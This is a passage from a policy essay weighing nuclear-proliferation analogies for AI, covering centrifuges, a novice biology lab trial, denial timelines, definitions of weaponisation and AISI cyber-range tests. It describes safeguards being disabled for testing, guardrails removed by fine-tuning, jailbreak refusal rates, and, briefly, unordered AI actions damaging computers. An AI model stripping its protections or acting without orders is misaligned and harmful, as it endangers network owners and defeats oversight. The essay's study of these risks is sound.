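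This evidence applies better to military weapons than to small, crude ones. *Analyzing knowledge production in Soviet bioweapons development*, a case study of a former production plant in Kazakhstan, concludes that money, recipes and equipment are not enough for a "militarily useful" weapon. Armies want weapons they can store, transport and rely on. A terrorist might not care about any of that, so the two decades the Americans needed are a poor estimate of how long a small, crude attack would take. The programmes also ended decades ago, and laboratory tools have improved since.

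### Centrifuges that most countries could build

Premise 1 is much better supported for uranium enrichment. In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, Kemp (2014) argued that nearly every country could build the basic gas centrifuge of the 1960s without foreign help or export-controlled materials. A secret centrifuge plant would also be very hard to detect. If he is right, governments can no longer rely on withholding technology.

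*Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (2025) quotes Kemp's comparison of centrifuges with the wartime plant at Oak Ridge, which used an older method called gaseous diffusion. Oak Ridge employed about 12,000 people at its peak, covered 44 acres and used nearly three times as much electricity as Detroit. By the 1960s, a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians could build a centrifuge plant that enriched enough uranium for one bomb a year. The plant would fit in a school cafeteria and run on one diesel generator, and by 2014 it might have cost as little as $20 million.

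In MIT News's *3 Questions*, Kemp said he had studied 21 centrifuge programmes and interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen countries. Summaries of his results differ slightly. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reports that 14 countries acquired centrifuges with minimal technical and human resources. The retired British diplomat Peter Jenkins writes in *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation* that 13 of the 20 countries with enrichment facilities built them without outside help.

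Some of the best-known programmes did get help. *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* (Wood, Glaser and Kemp, 2008) traces the technology from the Netherlands to Pakistan, and on to Libya, Iran and North Korea. This suggests that denying the recipients this technology would have slowed them down. It does not refute Kemp's later argument, since a country may buy what it could have developed more slowly itself.

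Kemp's view is also closer to the tacit-knowledge argument than it first appears. He told MIT News that a country still has to know how to run a research and development programme, and that weak institutions seem to have held back Libya and possibly Iraq. Libya failed despite having access to foreign centrifuge technology, much as Ouagrham-Gormley's account would predict. Kemp was writing about making the material, whereas MacKenzie and Spinardi were writing mainly about designing the bomb around it. A country could make the material easily and still need years to design the bomb.

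These studies support a weaker form of premise 1. With enough time, a competent government seeking a decades-old technology can probably acquire the skill it lacks. The premise is much less plausible for a new technology, a disorganised government or a small group working in secret. Technical difficulty also declines with time. Kemp, quoted in Nextgov, explains that the technology needed for nuclear weapons has not changed for half a century, while countries' own abilities have grown.

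### What counts as know-how in AI

In AI, know-how can mean the methods for training a model, the trained weights, or the knowledge that a model gives its user. An actor may have any one of these without the others, so it matters which one premise 1 refers to.

Training methods most resemble the nuclear case. Researchers publish some of them and companies keep others secret, but even a complete set of papers would not make a newcomer into a frontier developer. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites practitioners who say that many ideas work in small experiments but do poorly at larger scale. A team therefore has to run expensive tests or employ people who have learned to sense which ideas will work at scale. Scher estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of researchers are relevant to frontier development.

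Soviet engineers who had Fuchs's description of the bomb still had to learn how to build one. A thief who copies a model's weights can skip that step. The closest nuclear equivalent would be stealing a finished bomb, except that the owner would still have the original and the thief could make as many more as the available computers could run. The weights would also remain after the people who trained the model retired, so MacKenzie and Spinardi's hope that the world might lose the ability to make a weapon hardly applies to a file with thousands of copies.

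As with nuclear weapons, a thief who has the model's weights still needs other resources to use them. Running a large model takes advanced chips and electricity, and the supply of chips limits how many copies can work at once. Someone has to install the model, connect it to the tools the task requires and keep the machines running. Stealing the weights also does not teach the thief how to train a better model, so a thief who cannot already do that would fall behind. A government or large company could probably meet these needs. For a small group, the chips might be the main obstacle, at least until smaller models can do the same work.

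The third kind of know-how is what an ordinary user can learn from a model. A chatbot can explain a written procedure, which is explicit knowledge, but biological weapons programmes often failed even with plenty of it. In 2024 George Mason University summarised Ouagrham-Gormley's view that AI does not overcome the barrier, because new tools require new expertise.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

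Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this in a laboratory. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned about half to use leading AI models and the internet, and the rest to use only the internet. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants attended up to 39 four-hour sessions and worked alone on tasks that model the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence.

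The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. The virus was a type that biologists commonly use to deliver genes. Participants received goals but no protocols, and had to choose the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The companies' safety classifiers, which screen for dangerous requests, were off, so refusals by those filters cannot explain the results.

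Only four of the 77 people in the AI group (5.2 per cent) completed all three parts, compared with five of the 76 in the internet group (6.6 per cent), so the difference means very little. The AI group did somewhat better at growing cells, with 68.8 per cent succeeding against 55.3 per cent, and reached that goal about six days sooner. Its members also got further through the procedures, with higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

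Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues combined the tasks in a statistical model after the trial. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If 20 per cent of novices could complete a new task unaided, the central estimate implies that about 28 per cent could do it with AI. But the interval runs from 15 per cent, which would mean that AI made success less likely, to 52 per cent.

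The trial was too small to show that AI makes no difference. The researchers had planned for 18.8 per cent of the internet group to finish the core work, but just over a third of that share did. With so few completions, they calculated that the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. They also supplied the laboratory and materials and let participants tackle the tasks separately, so a real project would have been harder. But skilled users might have got much more from the same models. Two-fifths of the AI group never uploaded a picture for a model to examine.

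The results only partly support the tacit-knowledge argument. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because a video can show how a skilled person handles cells. But experts had expected cell culture to be difficult because people usually learn it from a mentor, and novices found it easier than expected. Novices struggled more with assembling DNA, partly because the models often gave them wrong sequences and recommended the wrong reagents, so their difficulties don't show that good written advice would fail.

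*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the research institute RAND, analysed the trial participants' transcripts. It found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice, which suggests that tacit knowledge was not the only barrier. It also found that 2026 models give more accurate advice. The trial may therefore understate how much current models would help a novice, although better advice need not improve a novice's lab work proportionately.

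Most newer evidence comes from computer-based tasks. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) describes a study in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet on eight sets of such tasks relevant to biosecurity. Nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models.

Robots might eventually make some manual skills unnecessary. In *ABC-Bench* (2026), a set of tests for AI agents, researchers had an OpenAI model write and run a protocol on a liquid-handling robot, which assembled DNA. The robot followed explicit instructions, so no one had to learn the movements. But this was one stage of a long process, in a working laboratory that already had the robot. A secret group would have to buy such equipment, maintain it and notice when an experiment had gone wrong.

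### How much time denial can buy

If a model gives its users dangerous know-how, governments could try to keep it from them. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose doing this by tracking advanced chips, securing model weights and adding misuse protections. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner shares their worry about terrorists but thinks the plan would eventually fail, because the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls quickly after someone first reaches it.

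Suppose that training a model with some dangerous ability costs *C* today, and that the cost halves every *h* months. A group with a budget *B* can then afford it after

*t* = *h* × log₂(*C*/*B*) months.

Suppose, for illustration, that *h* is six months. A group with a hundredth of the necessary money then has to wait about 40 months. If export controls make everything ten times as expensive for this group, the wait becomes 60 months, so even a very effective policy adds only 20 months. To add another 20 months, governments would have to raise the cost tenfold again.

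To illustrate the problem, Toner imagines that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking. Inspectors could at first watch large stocks and enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with enough land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Nuclear technology has not changed in this way, but she writes that an AI task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip a couple of years later. Controls on AI would therefore have to become more invasive each year, even as they achieved less.

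Others can get the capability much sooner if a developer publishes its model's weights, because they then don't have to pay for the training. Toner says that open equivalents of private frontier models appear months or years later. That range is wide for anyone planning a defence, since a hospital network might replace its vulnerable software in two years but would have little chance of doing so in two months.

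Open models also affect what a single developer can achieve by withholding its own. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial in which novices had five hours to plan the reconstruction of the 1918 influenza virus. Those using Kimi K3, an open-weight model, scored 6.6 on average, and those using the company's own Beam scored 0.4. The trial involved few people and no laboratory work, so the scores are weak evidence of whether either model could help someone reconstruct the virus. But if the scores are roughly right, withholding Beam would have denied novices little that they could not already get elsewhere.

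Delay still has value, as Toner accepts. She calls the period between a dangerous ability first appearing in a model and becoming widely available an "adaptation buffer", and wants governments to use it to prepare. They could screen orders for synthetic DNA, stockpile protective equipment or help power companies fix their systems. She supports limited measures that lengthen this period, and says that many advocates of non-proliferation, when pressed, want only a delay of a year or two. Jenkins describes Kemp's view of centrifuge controls similarly, as a hurdle that slows a country down. The disagreement is mostly about how to use the extra time. If defenders do nothing with an extra year, they will have paid for the controls and will still face the same threat when the year ends.

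Toner admits that very fast progress could make the buffer too short. She also limits her argument to fixed levels of capability. Chip controls may still reduce the number of organisations able to train the most advanced models, because that always takes the largest computing clusters of the day. Denial does not affect what the first developer might do, since it already has the weights and the people who made them.

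### Keeping training methods secret

Chip controls lose some of their effect whenever someone finds a way to train an equally capable model with fewer chips. Scher, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, therefore thinks an international halt to superintelligence development would also have to restrict research. His list of 28 ways to support such restrictions includes reviewing papers before publication and preventing algorithms and data from spreading.

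Other people can rediscover a secret method. Scher cites an analysis of the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two models from Meta and the Chinese company DeepSeek. Researchers had developed around half of these innovations with computing power equivalent to fewer than eight H100s, a type of advanced AI chip. That is more than most people own, but Scher knows of no way to find every cluster of that size. Secrecy did not stop uranium enrichment from spreading, and it might fail sooner for AI methods because a rival does not need a factory to test an idea.

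Secrecy would be more useful for methods that researchers can prove only at large scale. Several of the most important innovations bring different benefits in small and large training runs, so a rival who guessed the idea would still need many chips to confirm it. The small number of skilled researchers also helps. Scher guesses that a legal ban would cut worldwide frontier research to between 1 and 10 per cent of its previous level of effort, though he calls the figure speculative.

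Both advantages depend on people continuing to do most of the research. Scher expects AI systems to take over a large share of it, perhaps all. That would make monitoring harder, because a government can watch a few thousand experts far more easily than it can find every copy of a model file. Anyone who stole a model that could do this work would also get much of the research skill that a thief now has to hire.

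## How close a general-purpose AI model is to a weapon

According to premise 2, the step from capability to weapon is short and easy to hide. For a bomb, the end of that step is fairly clear, because the government has a working device. But an AI model that can break into computer networks may be the same file before and after someone decides to attack with it, so how long the step takes depends on what counts as weaponising the model.

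### A definition by intent and capability

In *The LLM Mirage*, Berkeley researchers Gupta and Reddie (2026) argue that American officials have treated computing power as a measure of danger without first defining the danger. They define AI weaponisation as either the "intentional employment" of a system or its "objective immediate capability" to produce certain effects. These effects are physical, digital or psychological harm, a decisive advantage in conflict, or material help with any of these.

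Because the definition uses "or", meeting either alternative is enough. Under the first, a terrorist who uses a model to design a poison has weaponised it, while a toxicologist who studies the same poison has not. Under the second, a system that can write zero-day exploits, which attack flaws the software's makers don't yet know about, is a weaponised capability whatever its developer intends. Gupta and Reddie added the second alternative because intent is hard to prove and a poor basis for prevention, which is close to premise 4.

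The definition covers only models that can cause harm immediately or after "trivial modification", so a crop-monitoring model that would need substantial retraining to recognise military targets doesn't count. A model's size is irrelevant. The Ukrainian military runs models with only millions of parameters on modest hardware, and these are closer to weapons than many far larger chatbots. The approach comes from the law of armed conflict, which considers a weapon's effects and foreseeable use as well as its physical form. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires states, but not companies, to review new weapons in this way.

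Under the second alternative, a sufficiently capable model is already weaponised, so premise 2 is true by definition and cannot be tested. A narrower definition avoids this by requiring both readiness and purpose. An actor weaponises an AI model when it makes the model ready to carry out or materially assist an attack or coercion, with no more than trivial work left, and holds or uses it for that purpose. Readiness covers the model's weights and the tools, computer access and instructions it needs. Outsiders can infer purpose from the arrangements around the model, much as chemical inspectors compare a factory's stocks with its sales. A list of a rival's power stations, loaded into the system as targets, would be strong evidence.

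Developers' own thresholds mostly concern readiness. OpenAI's "Critical" level, for example, depends on what a model can do, regardless of who instructs it. Some thresholds are also precautionary. *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly* (Herzog, Berke and colleagues, 2026) cites an industry report that found several developers had added restrictions because they could not rule out that their models would help novices make chemical or biological weapons. Adding restrictions for this reason does not show that a model can give such help, let alone that anyone has weaponised it.

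### Four hard cases

The first hard case is a model that defenders use to find software flaws. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes how the institute's engineers used frontier models to search their own cloud systems for mistakes that an attacker would also want to find. Gupta and Reddie's second alternative would probably cover a model that was good enough at this, even if only defenders ever used it. Under the narrower definition, nobody has weaponised the model, because the engineers want to repair the mistakes it finds.

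Trials in cyber defence also show how much work it can take to turn a model into a useful tool. *When AI leaves the lab*, a British government account of such trials, reports that "The model matters less than how it's used". Teams got the best results when they gave models small, well-defined jobs within a larger process and kept a human expert in charge of anything important. Building such a process takes time, but a team that has built one could use parts of it to attack someone else's network.

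Giving the same model to an intelligence agency doesn't by itself weaponise it, because one agency may have both defensive and offensive uses for a model. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which helps organisations defend themselves, is part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ. If an agency connects the model to attack tools and assigns it foreign targets, the agency has weaponised it, and so has the developer if it adapted the model for that job. A model that only summarises intercepted messages is harder to classify. Gupta and Reddie would include intelligence analysis if it could plausibly change the outcome of a war, but under the narrower definition it would have to assist a particular attack or threat.

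A model version without misuse protections, kept for internal testing, is in most respects ready to use as a weapon, but it isn't intended as one. Such versions are a normal part of safety work. AISI explains that developers usually deploy frontier models with filters that block dangerous behaviour. As a trusted tester, it can disable these filters to measure what a model can do. The nearest nuclear comparison is a stock of separated plutonium under inspection. The stock is lawful and nobody has made a weapon from it, but much of the work needed to make one is already done.

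When a model's weights are openly published, the person who makes it ready for use as a weapon usually doesn't know the person who intends to use it that way. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, note that users can cheaply remove a model's guardrails by fine-tuning it, or training it a little further on new data. That seems to pass the test of trivial modification. Instead of relying on guardrails, developers can remove dangerous material from the data before training. AISI assessed this method on open-weight protein models in October 2026 and found it effective and selective, but not necessarily durable against fine-tuning. A company that publishes weights has not weaponised them unless it wants an attack, but it has brought everyone who downloads them closer to a weapon and cannot take the files back.

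### The routes from developer to weapon

These cases suggest that a developer's capability could become a weapon in several ways, some of which depend much less than others on the company's intent.

| Route | Who supplies the harmful purpose | What the company must intend |
|---|---|---|
| The company's own use | Its leaders | To attack or coerce |
| Supply to a state | The government | To supply the model, unless the state compels it |
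| Misuse by insiders | An employee or small group | Nothing |
| Theft | The thief | Nothing |
| Misuse by customers | The customer | Only to sell access |
| Open release | Someone who downloads the weights | To publish |
| Action that nobody ordered | Nobody | Nothing |

Only the first route requires the company to want a weapon, so the others would remain open even if outsiders could prove that its leaders were peaceful. Closing those routes takes different measures, such as better security against theft or a decision not to publish. The last route does not count as weaponisation on the narrower definition, because nobody holds the system for the purpose of attacking. It can still damage people's computers, as the incidents of 2026 showed.

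Misuse protections mainly lengthen the customer's route. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in tests of attempts to trick it into forbidden cyber assistance, up from 59 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt were independent, the chance that at least one of ten got through would be

1 − 0.915¹⁰ ≈ 59 per cent.

This is only a rough guide, because real attempts are not independent and OpenAI applies stricter limits to accounts it considers higher risk. An attack also takes much more than one forbidden answer. Even so, a high refusal rate is more likely to slow a persistent customer than to stop one. It would not slow the developer, who can turn the protections off.

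### Conversion without a workshop

A government that wants to turn a peaceful nuclear programme into a bomb must enrich uranium or separate plutonium, shape the metal, assemble the device and find a way to deliver it. The IAEA estimates that even a well-prepared country would need at least about a week. Each of these steps can leave traces, and Klyman and Piliero add that other countries can fairly easily notice large movements of reactors, fuel, centrifuges and scientists across borders.

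A developer with a cyber-capable model may be able to turn it into a weapon without moving it off the company's computers, by changing only who instructs it and which protections are on. Those computers can record who used the model and what commands it ran, but outsiders see the records only if the company hands them over.

The model also needs software that lets it run commands, use tools and keep track of a long task. Booz Allen Hamilton's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) argues that testing a model without this software understates the risk. The company is a defence contractor with an interest in selling cyber services, but its point matches the British government's experience of defensive work. Frontier developers already build this software for their own products and tests, so needing it would rarely delay them for long.

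The rule for useful warning in nuclear inspections, *D* + *R* < *C*, would be very hard to satisfy here. If a developer's engineers needed two days to remove the protections, connect attack tools and choose targets, monthly inspections would almost certainly miss the preparations. Governments could hardly agree on a response in that time, even if someone raised the alarm at once.

A cyberattack does give its victim some further time, because the attack itself is not instantaneous. If it takes *A* hours, the victim can still limit the damage when

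*D* + *R* < *A*,

where *D* is now the time the victim needs to notice the intrusion and *R* the time to cut off the affected machines. In the hardest network test that AISI has published, the faster of the two successful models took a median of 15.4 hours. A company with a good security team on duty day and night might manage to respond in that time. So the short conversion time is a bigger problem for inspectors than for network defenders, who can act without first proving what the developer was planning.

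### Whether AI has a civil side and a military side

Klyman and Piliero argue that nuclear diplomacy benefits from hard lines between peaceful and military use. A country can run power reactors without enriching uranium to bomb grade or reprocessing spent fuel, and the US has nuclear energy arrangements aimed at preventing proliferation with nearly 50 countries. They say no "narrow capability" separates peaceful AI systems from harmful ones. The same model might help a chemist make a new drug and a terrorist make a neurotoxin.

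They overstate the nuclear side of the contrast when they write that these two processes have no peaceful purpose. Some countries reprocess spent fuel to recycle the plutonium, and the NPT allows them to. Diplomats drew part of today's line by choosing thresholds, such as 20 per cent enrichment, on a continuous scale. Governments could try to draw an artificial line for AI too, for example around who may run a model with its protections off. An inspector would find this harder to check than the enrichment of a uranium sample.

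Horowitz and Kahn (2025) argue in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* that AI is "not a weapon at all" because it is so general. The most geopolitically important use of splitting the atom is the bomb, and nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy. They expect the most common uses of AI, by contrast, to be commercial, or to be military tasks that involve no weapon, such as decision support. They also argue that AI has no scarce input comparable to plutonium, and that its strategic value rises gradually with performance, whereas even an old nuclear weapon transforms its owner's position.

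People who agree that AI has no clear civil-military line still disagree about what to do. Horowitz and Kahn favour standards bodies like those for civil aviation and telecommunications, and think time spent on an "IAEA for AI" is wasted. Klyman and Piliero want rules about behaviour. They cite the 2015 pledge by Presidents Obama and Xi not to steal intellectual property through cyberattacks, which left both countries' hacking abilities intact. They would also require companies to assess risks before deployment. Gupta and Reddie would test directly what each system can do and adjust export controls to the results. Someone persuaded by the nuclear comparison could disagree with all of them and conclude that if governments cannot allow the peaceful version and ban the military one, they must limit the capability itself, as the consultants proposed in 1946.

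Horowitz and Kahn's main argument is a weaker objection to premise 2 than it may appear, because the number of peaceful uses a technology has doesn't determine how long a harmful use takes to prepare. A model with thousands of peaceful uses could still be two days from a weapon. Generality does give control a bigger downside, because a limit on the model also limits its peaceful uses. Their point about gradual value is a stronger objection. A nuclear weapon destroys a city whatever software the city runs, but a model is useful for a cyberattack only if it is good enough to beat the target's defences, so the time it takes to turn a model into a weapon depends on the target.

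### Tests on simulated networks

AISI measures this with cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model tries to take over without human help. One range, "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack on a company, from scouting the network to controlling all of it. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human expert 20 hours. In April 2026 AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. Across all its attempts it averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model.

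In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of the same model had completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts. With so few attempts, the rise from three to six could easily be chance. But the newer version also completed a second range, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts. The earlier version had never finished this range, which involves the kind of system that runs industrial equipment.

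Both networks were easy targets. The attacker started with access to the network, and neither network had active defenders or defensive software. The model was also not penalised for actions that would normally set off an alarm. AISI concluded in April that the model could attack at least small, weakly defended and vulnerable company systems once someone had given it access. This is good evidence that a general-purpose model can be close to a weapon against a neglected network, but attacks on a well-defended bank or power company remain almost untested.

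AISI then built harder ranges, and on 1 December it published results from the hardest, Zero Energy, which represents the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that this network has stronger security controls than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted route for an attacker to follow. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the models received only the goal of gaining control of the research systems. They formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools.

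Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra solved the simulated network in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. If the runs were independent, we can be 95 per cent confident that GPT-6.2 Astra would solve this network at least 78 per cent of the time. The network had taken five months to design, build and secure, and a typical successful run cost $168.

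Zero Energy still lacked much of what protects a large organisation. It ran automated protection software, but no person or AI system responded to the attack. The testers had turned off some Windows security features that did not work well in the simulation. It had no real users or cloud services. A mistake in the router's settings let the models reach protected internal systems from the start, though without login details. AISI had also disabled the models' misuse protections.

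The missing security team matters most for premise 2, that the step is easy to hide, because a test in which nobody is watching cannot measure how well a model avoids detection. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes the NCSC's Peter Haigh, who warned that the results did not prove that AI could reliably break into any hardened organisation, or that a model could evade a capable security team.

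There are also reasons to think the test understates the danger. Haigh thought the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes AISI's view that its findings are "a floor, not a ceiling", and Help Net Security reports that bigger budgets or a human guiding the model could improve the results. The models' limits may also be temporary. In February AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks that models could reliably complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, or grown nearly sixfold a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat that trend, although AISI had only six tasks long enough to challenge them.

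Tests on real products give a more mixed picture. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes challenges in which the model must find unknown flaws in real software and hardware. Astra solved 63 per cent of easy challenges, 30 per cent of medium ones and 39 per cent of hard ones, roughly two to four times the rates for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any in the top category, "Elite". An attacker with Astra would therefore still fail against many real targets, but an attacker who can choose among thousands does not need to succeed against most of them.

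### Attacks with tools made for defenders

Criminals have already turned general-purpose models into simpler weapons, which takes little extra work. UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks* relays an NCSC warning that since September 2026 attackers have been using autonomous tools designed for defenders to test their own security. Some of these tools, such as Artex and Cairn, are free to download. The attackers broke into some organisations and disrupted others. O Liberal's *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro* reports the same warning and adds that attackers combine the tools with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to others.

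Here the attackers did little more to turn the model into a weapon than download a program and choose a victim. But the NCSC stressed that they were exploiting simple weaknesses, such as easily guessed passwords, rather than new flaws. AI made the attacks faster and more persistent. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) similarly forecasts that AI will increase the speed and scale of hostile actors' work but not fundamentally change their goals. These attackers already intended to do harm, so their behaviour is evidence about premise 2, not about whether capability tempts people who would otherwise do no harm.

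More advanced attacks could follow the same route if open models keep improving. In 2026 AISI found that leading open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind the frontier on cyber tasks, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. OpenAI began releasing Astra in September 2026, so if the gap stayed the same, an open model with similar cyber skills would appear between January and April 2027. Its users could remove any protections. This projection is rough because AISI measured the gap on earlier models, and Astra may have widened it.

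### The physical work that biology still needs

A cyber-capable model can carry out much of an attack itself, because both the model and its target are on computers. A biological attack needs a living agent or a toxin that someone has to make. In December 2025 AISI reported that frontier models had far surpassed PhD-level experts, who scored 38 per cent, on its written biology questions. It cautioned that knowledge alone was "far from sufficient" for a model to match the laboratory support a PhD researcher can give. Models had also made considerable progress at writing protocols and solving laboratory problems, skills closer to what an attacker would need.

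Gupta and Reddie draw a similar distinction between what models know and what they can do. A model may answer detailed questions about a chemical weapon's ingredients but be unable to design a workable way to make the weapon. Some systems can go further, and they cite work in which AI built for drug discovery generated thousands of potentially lethal compounds. That output is still a list of designs, and someone must obtain the ingredients, make the compound and test whether it is as toxic as the model predicted.

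A person making a biological weapon also has to grow the agent, keep it alive and find a way to spread it. Few of the novices in the laboratory trial completed the core tasks, which covered only part of this process. The work could take months and requires purchases and premises that an outsider might notice.

A company may therefore be much closer to one weapon than to another. Astra's developer would already have nearly everything it needed to attack a poorly defended network. To make a biological weapon, it would still need a laboratory, materials and experienced staff, however well its model answered questions about viruses. A government that already has all three would have much less left to do, so supplying it with the model could be more dangerous than leaving the model with the company.

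## How often states with the capability built the weapon

Premise 3 is that those who can build the weapon tend to build it. Companies have held dangerous AI models for only a few years, so the best evidence comes from governments with nuclear technology. Researchers now have many more cases than the handful Denis Healey had in 1960, when he claimed that no country able to build nuclear weapons had resisted the temptation.

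### Thirty-one countries and ten arsenals

Fuhrmann and Tkach (2015) found in *Almost nuclear* that 31 countries developed the capacity to build nuclear bombs between 1939 and 2012, and that 10 of them later acquired arsenals. The ten are the nine countries that have nuclear weapons today and South Africa, which built a few and later dismantled them. Healey's generalisation has failed, but one in three is still a high rate for a weapon that can destroy a city.

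The fraction of capable states that built nuclear weapons depends on what counts as capability. Fuhrmann and Tkach included any country with a plant for enriching uranium or reprocessing spent fuel, because obtaining fissile material is the hardest step in making a bomb. They searched public sources for such plants in the 69 countries that had operated a research reactor, and found 241 plants. Their definition was fairly broad. Two-fifths of the plants were laboratory-scale, and Yugoslavia qualified although it could produce only small amounts of plutonium. Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, said in 2004 that 40 countries could make nuclear weapons, which would reduce the fraction to a quarter. Counting every country with a civil nuclear programme could reduce it to about one in seven.

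A more serious problem is that many of these countries wanted the bomb before they built their plants. The US, for example, built its enrichment plant at Oak Ridge to get uranium for a weapon. Of the 31 countries, 22 built at least one plant partly for military purposes, including all ten that acquired arsenals. Their plants therefore provide little evidence about whether having the capability tempts a country to build a weapon.

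The other nine countries had only civilian plants, and none of them built a bomb. This result was almost guaranteed, because Fuhrmann and Tkach classed a plant as military if it ever made material for bombs. A country that used its civilian plant for a weapon would no longer have counted as civilian. A fair test of premise 3 needs a capability that countries usually acquire for reasons other than building a weapon.

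### Countries with power reactors

Power reactors come closer to this, since most governments build them for electricity. Miller used them to test Holdren's claim about temptation. He counted a country as having an energy programme if it had a power reactor operating or under construction, and as pursuing weapons if it took an important step towards them, such as a cabinet-level decision or work on technology with no other use.

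Between 1945 and 2009, 28 countries had nuclear energy programmes and never pursued nuclear weapons. Eleven of them are weaker evidence of restraint, because seven inherited their reactors at independence and four never finished building theirs. The other 17 built and ran their own, including Finland, Japan and both Germanys, all of which had reason to fear a neighbour.

Miller also looked at the 17 countries that pursued weapons after 1954, when the Soviet Union connected the first power reactor to a grid. Ten had a nuclear energy programme at some point during their pursuit, but in five of these, including France and South Africa, the weapons programme came first. Argentina was the only country with a reactor already running when its weapons programme began, and scholars still dispute whether it ever wanted a bomb.

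These lists alone cannot show whether reactors made a weapons programme more likely, because most countries had neither. Miller therefore compared the annual chance of starting one, using data from 1954 to 2000 in which each country counts once for every year. If the annual chance is *a*, the chance of at least one start in 30 years is

1 − (1 − *a*)³⁰.

The table applies this formula to his rates. The number of starts follows from multiplying each rate by its country-years.

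| Country's situation | Country-years | Weapons programmes started | Annual chance | Chance over 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reactor operating | 5,606 | 14 | 0.25% | 7.2% |
| Reactor operating | 592 | 1 | 0.17% | 5.0% |
| No reactor operating or under construction | 5,418 | 11 | 0.20% | 5.8% |
| Reactor operating or under construction | 780 | 4 | 0.51% | 14.2% |

Countries with a working reactor were slightly less likely than other countries to start a weapons programme, but when reactors under construction are also counted, countries with reactors were more than twice as likely to start one. The second result has a *p*-value of 0.10, meaning that a gap at least this large would appear about one time in ten even if energy programmes made no difference. The gap may also reflect governments that already wanted a bomb and ordered a reactor as a first step, rather than governments tempted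 by having a reactor. Their weapons programmes would then begin during construction. Miller tried to limit this problem by comparing reactors in one year with weapons programmes begun in the next, but a government can plan more than a year ahead.

Countries with reactors also tend to be richer and more industrial, which might lead them to seek weapons anyway. To separate these effects, Miller ran nine statistical models, combining three measures of an energy programme with three sets of controls. The controls covered the passage of time, then wealth and industry, then political conditions such as rivalries, recent military disputes and nuclear-armed allies. The estimated effect of an energy programme was not statistically significant in any model, and it was negative in seven.

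The strongest support for the temptation claim came from a model that controlled only for time, in which countries with an energy programme had about 2.7 times the odds of starting a weapons programme. When Miller removed Iran, whose reactor project was dormant when its weapons programme began, the figure fell to about 2.1 and was no longer close to significant. With Iran included and controls added for wealth and industry, it was 1.4. In that same model, basic industrial capacity multiplied the odds by 7.24, making it a much stronger predictor than an energy programme.

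These results depend on just 15 weapons programmes. Pakistan launched its weapons programme eleven months before its first power reactor began operating in December 1972. If the reactor had opened two years earlier, the annual rate for countries with working reactors would have doubled to about 0.34 per cent, and Miller's first comparison would have been reversed. The 30-year figures are also imprecise. Even if every country-year were independent, four starts in 780 country-years would be compatible with a 30-year chance anywhere from about 4 to 33 per cent.

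Miller accepts that his tests have limited statistical power. He argues, however, that a strong effect from energy programmes should have produced large positive estimates with wide margins of error, whereas most of his were small and negative. This is a good argument against a strong effect, but it does not exclude a modest one, such as the 40 per cent increase in odds from the model with economic controls. Miller's results suggest that few governments decided to build the weapon because they had a power programme, but they do not show that none did.

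He also asked whether an energy programme helped countries that were already trying to build nuclear weapons. Of the nine that had one by the end of their weapons effort, four succeeded, compared with three of the eight that did not. North Korea is hard to classify, because a foreign consortium briefly worked on a power reactor there before its first nuclear test. If it is counted as having an energy programme, the success rates become 50 per cent with a programme and about 29 per cent without. But two other datasets, which differ on which countries had weapons programmes, show no clear advantage wherever North Korea is placed.

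### Studies that found a link

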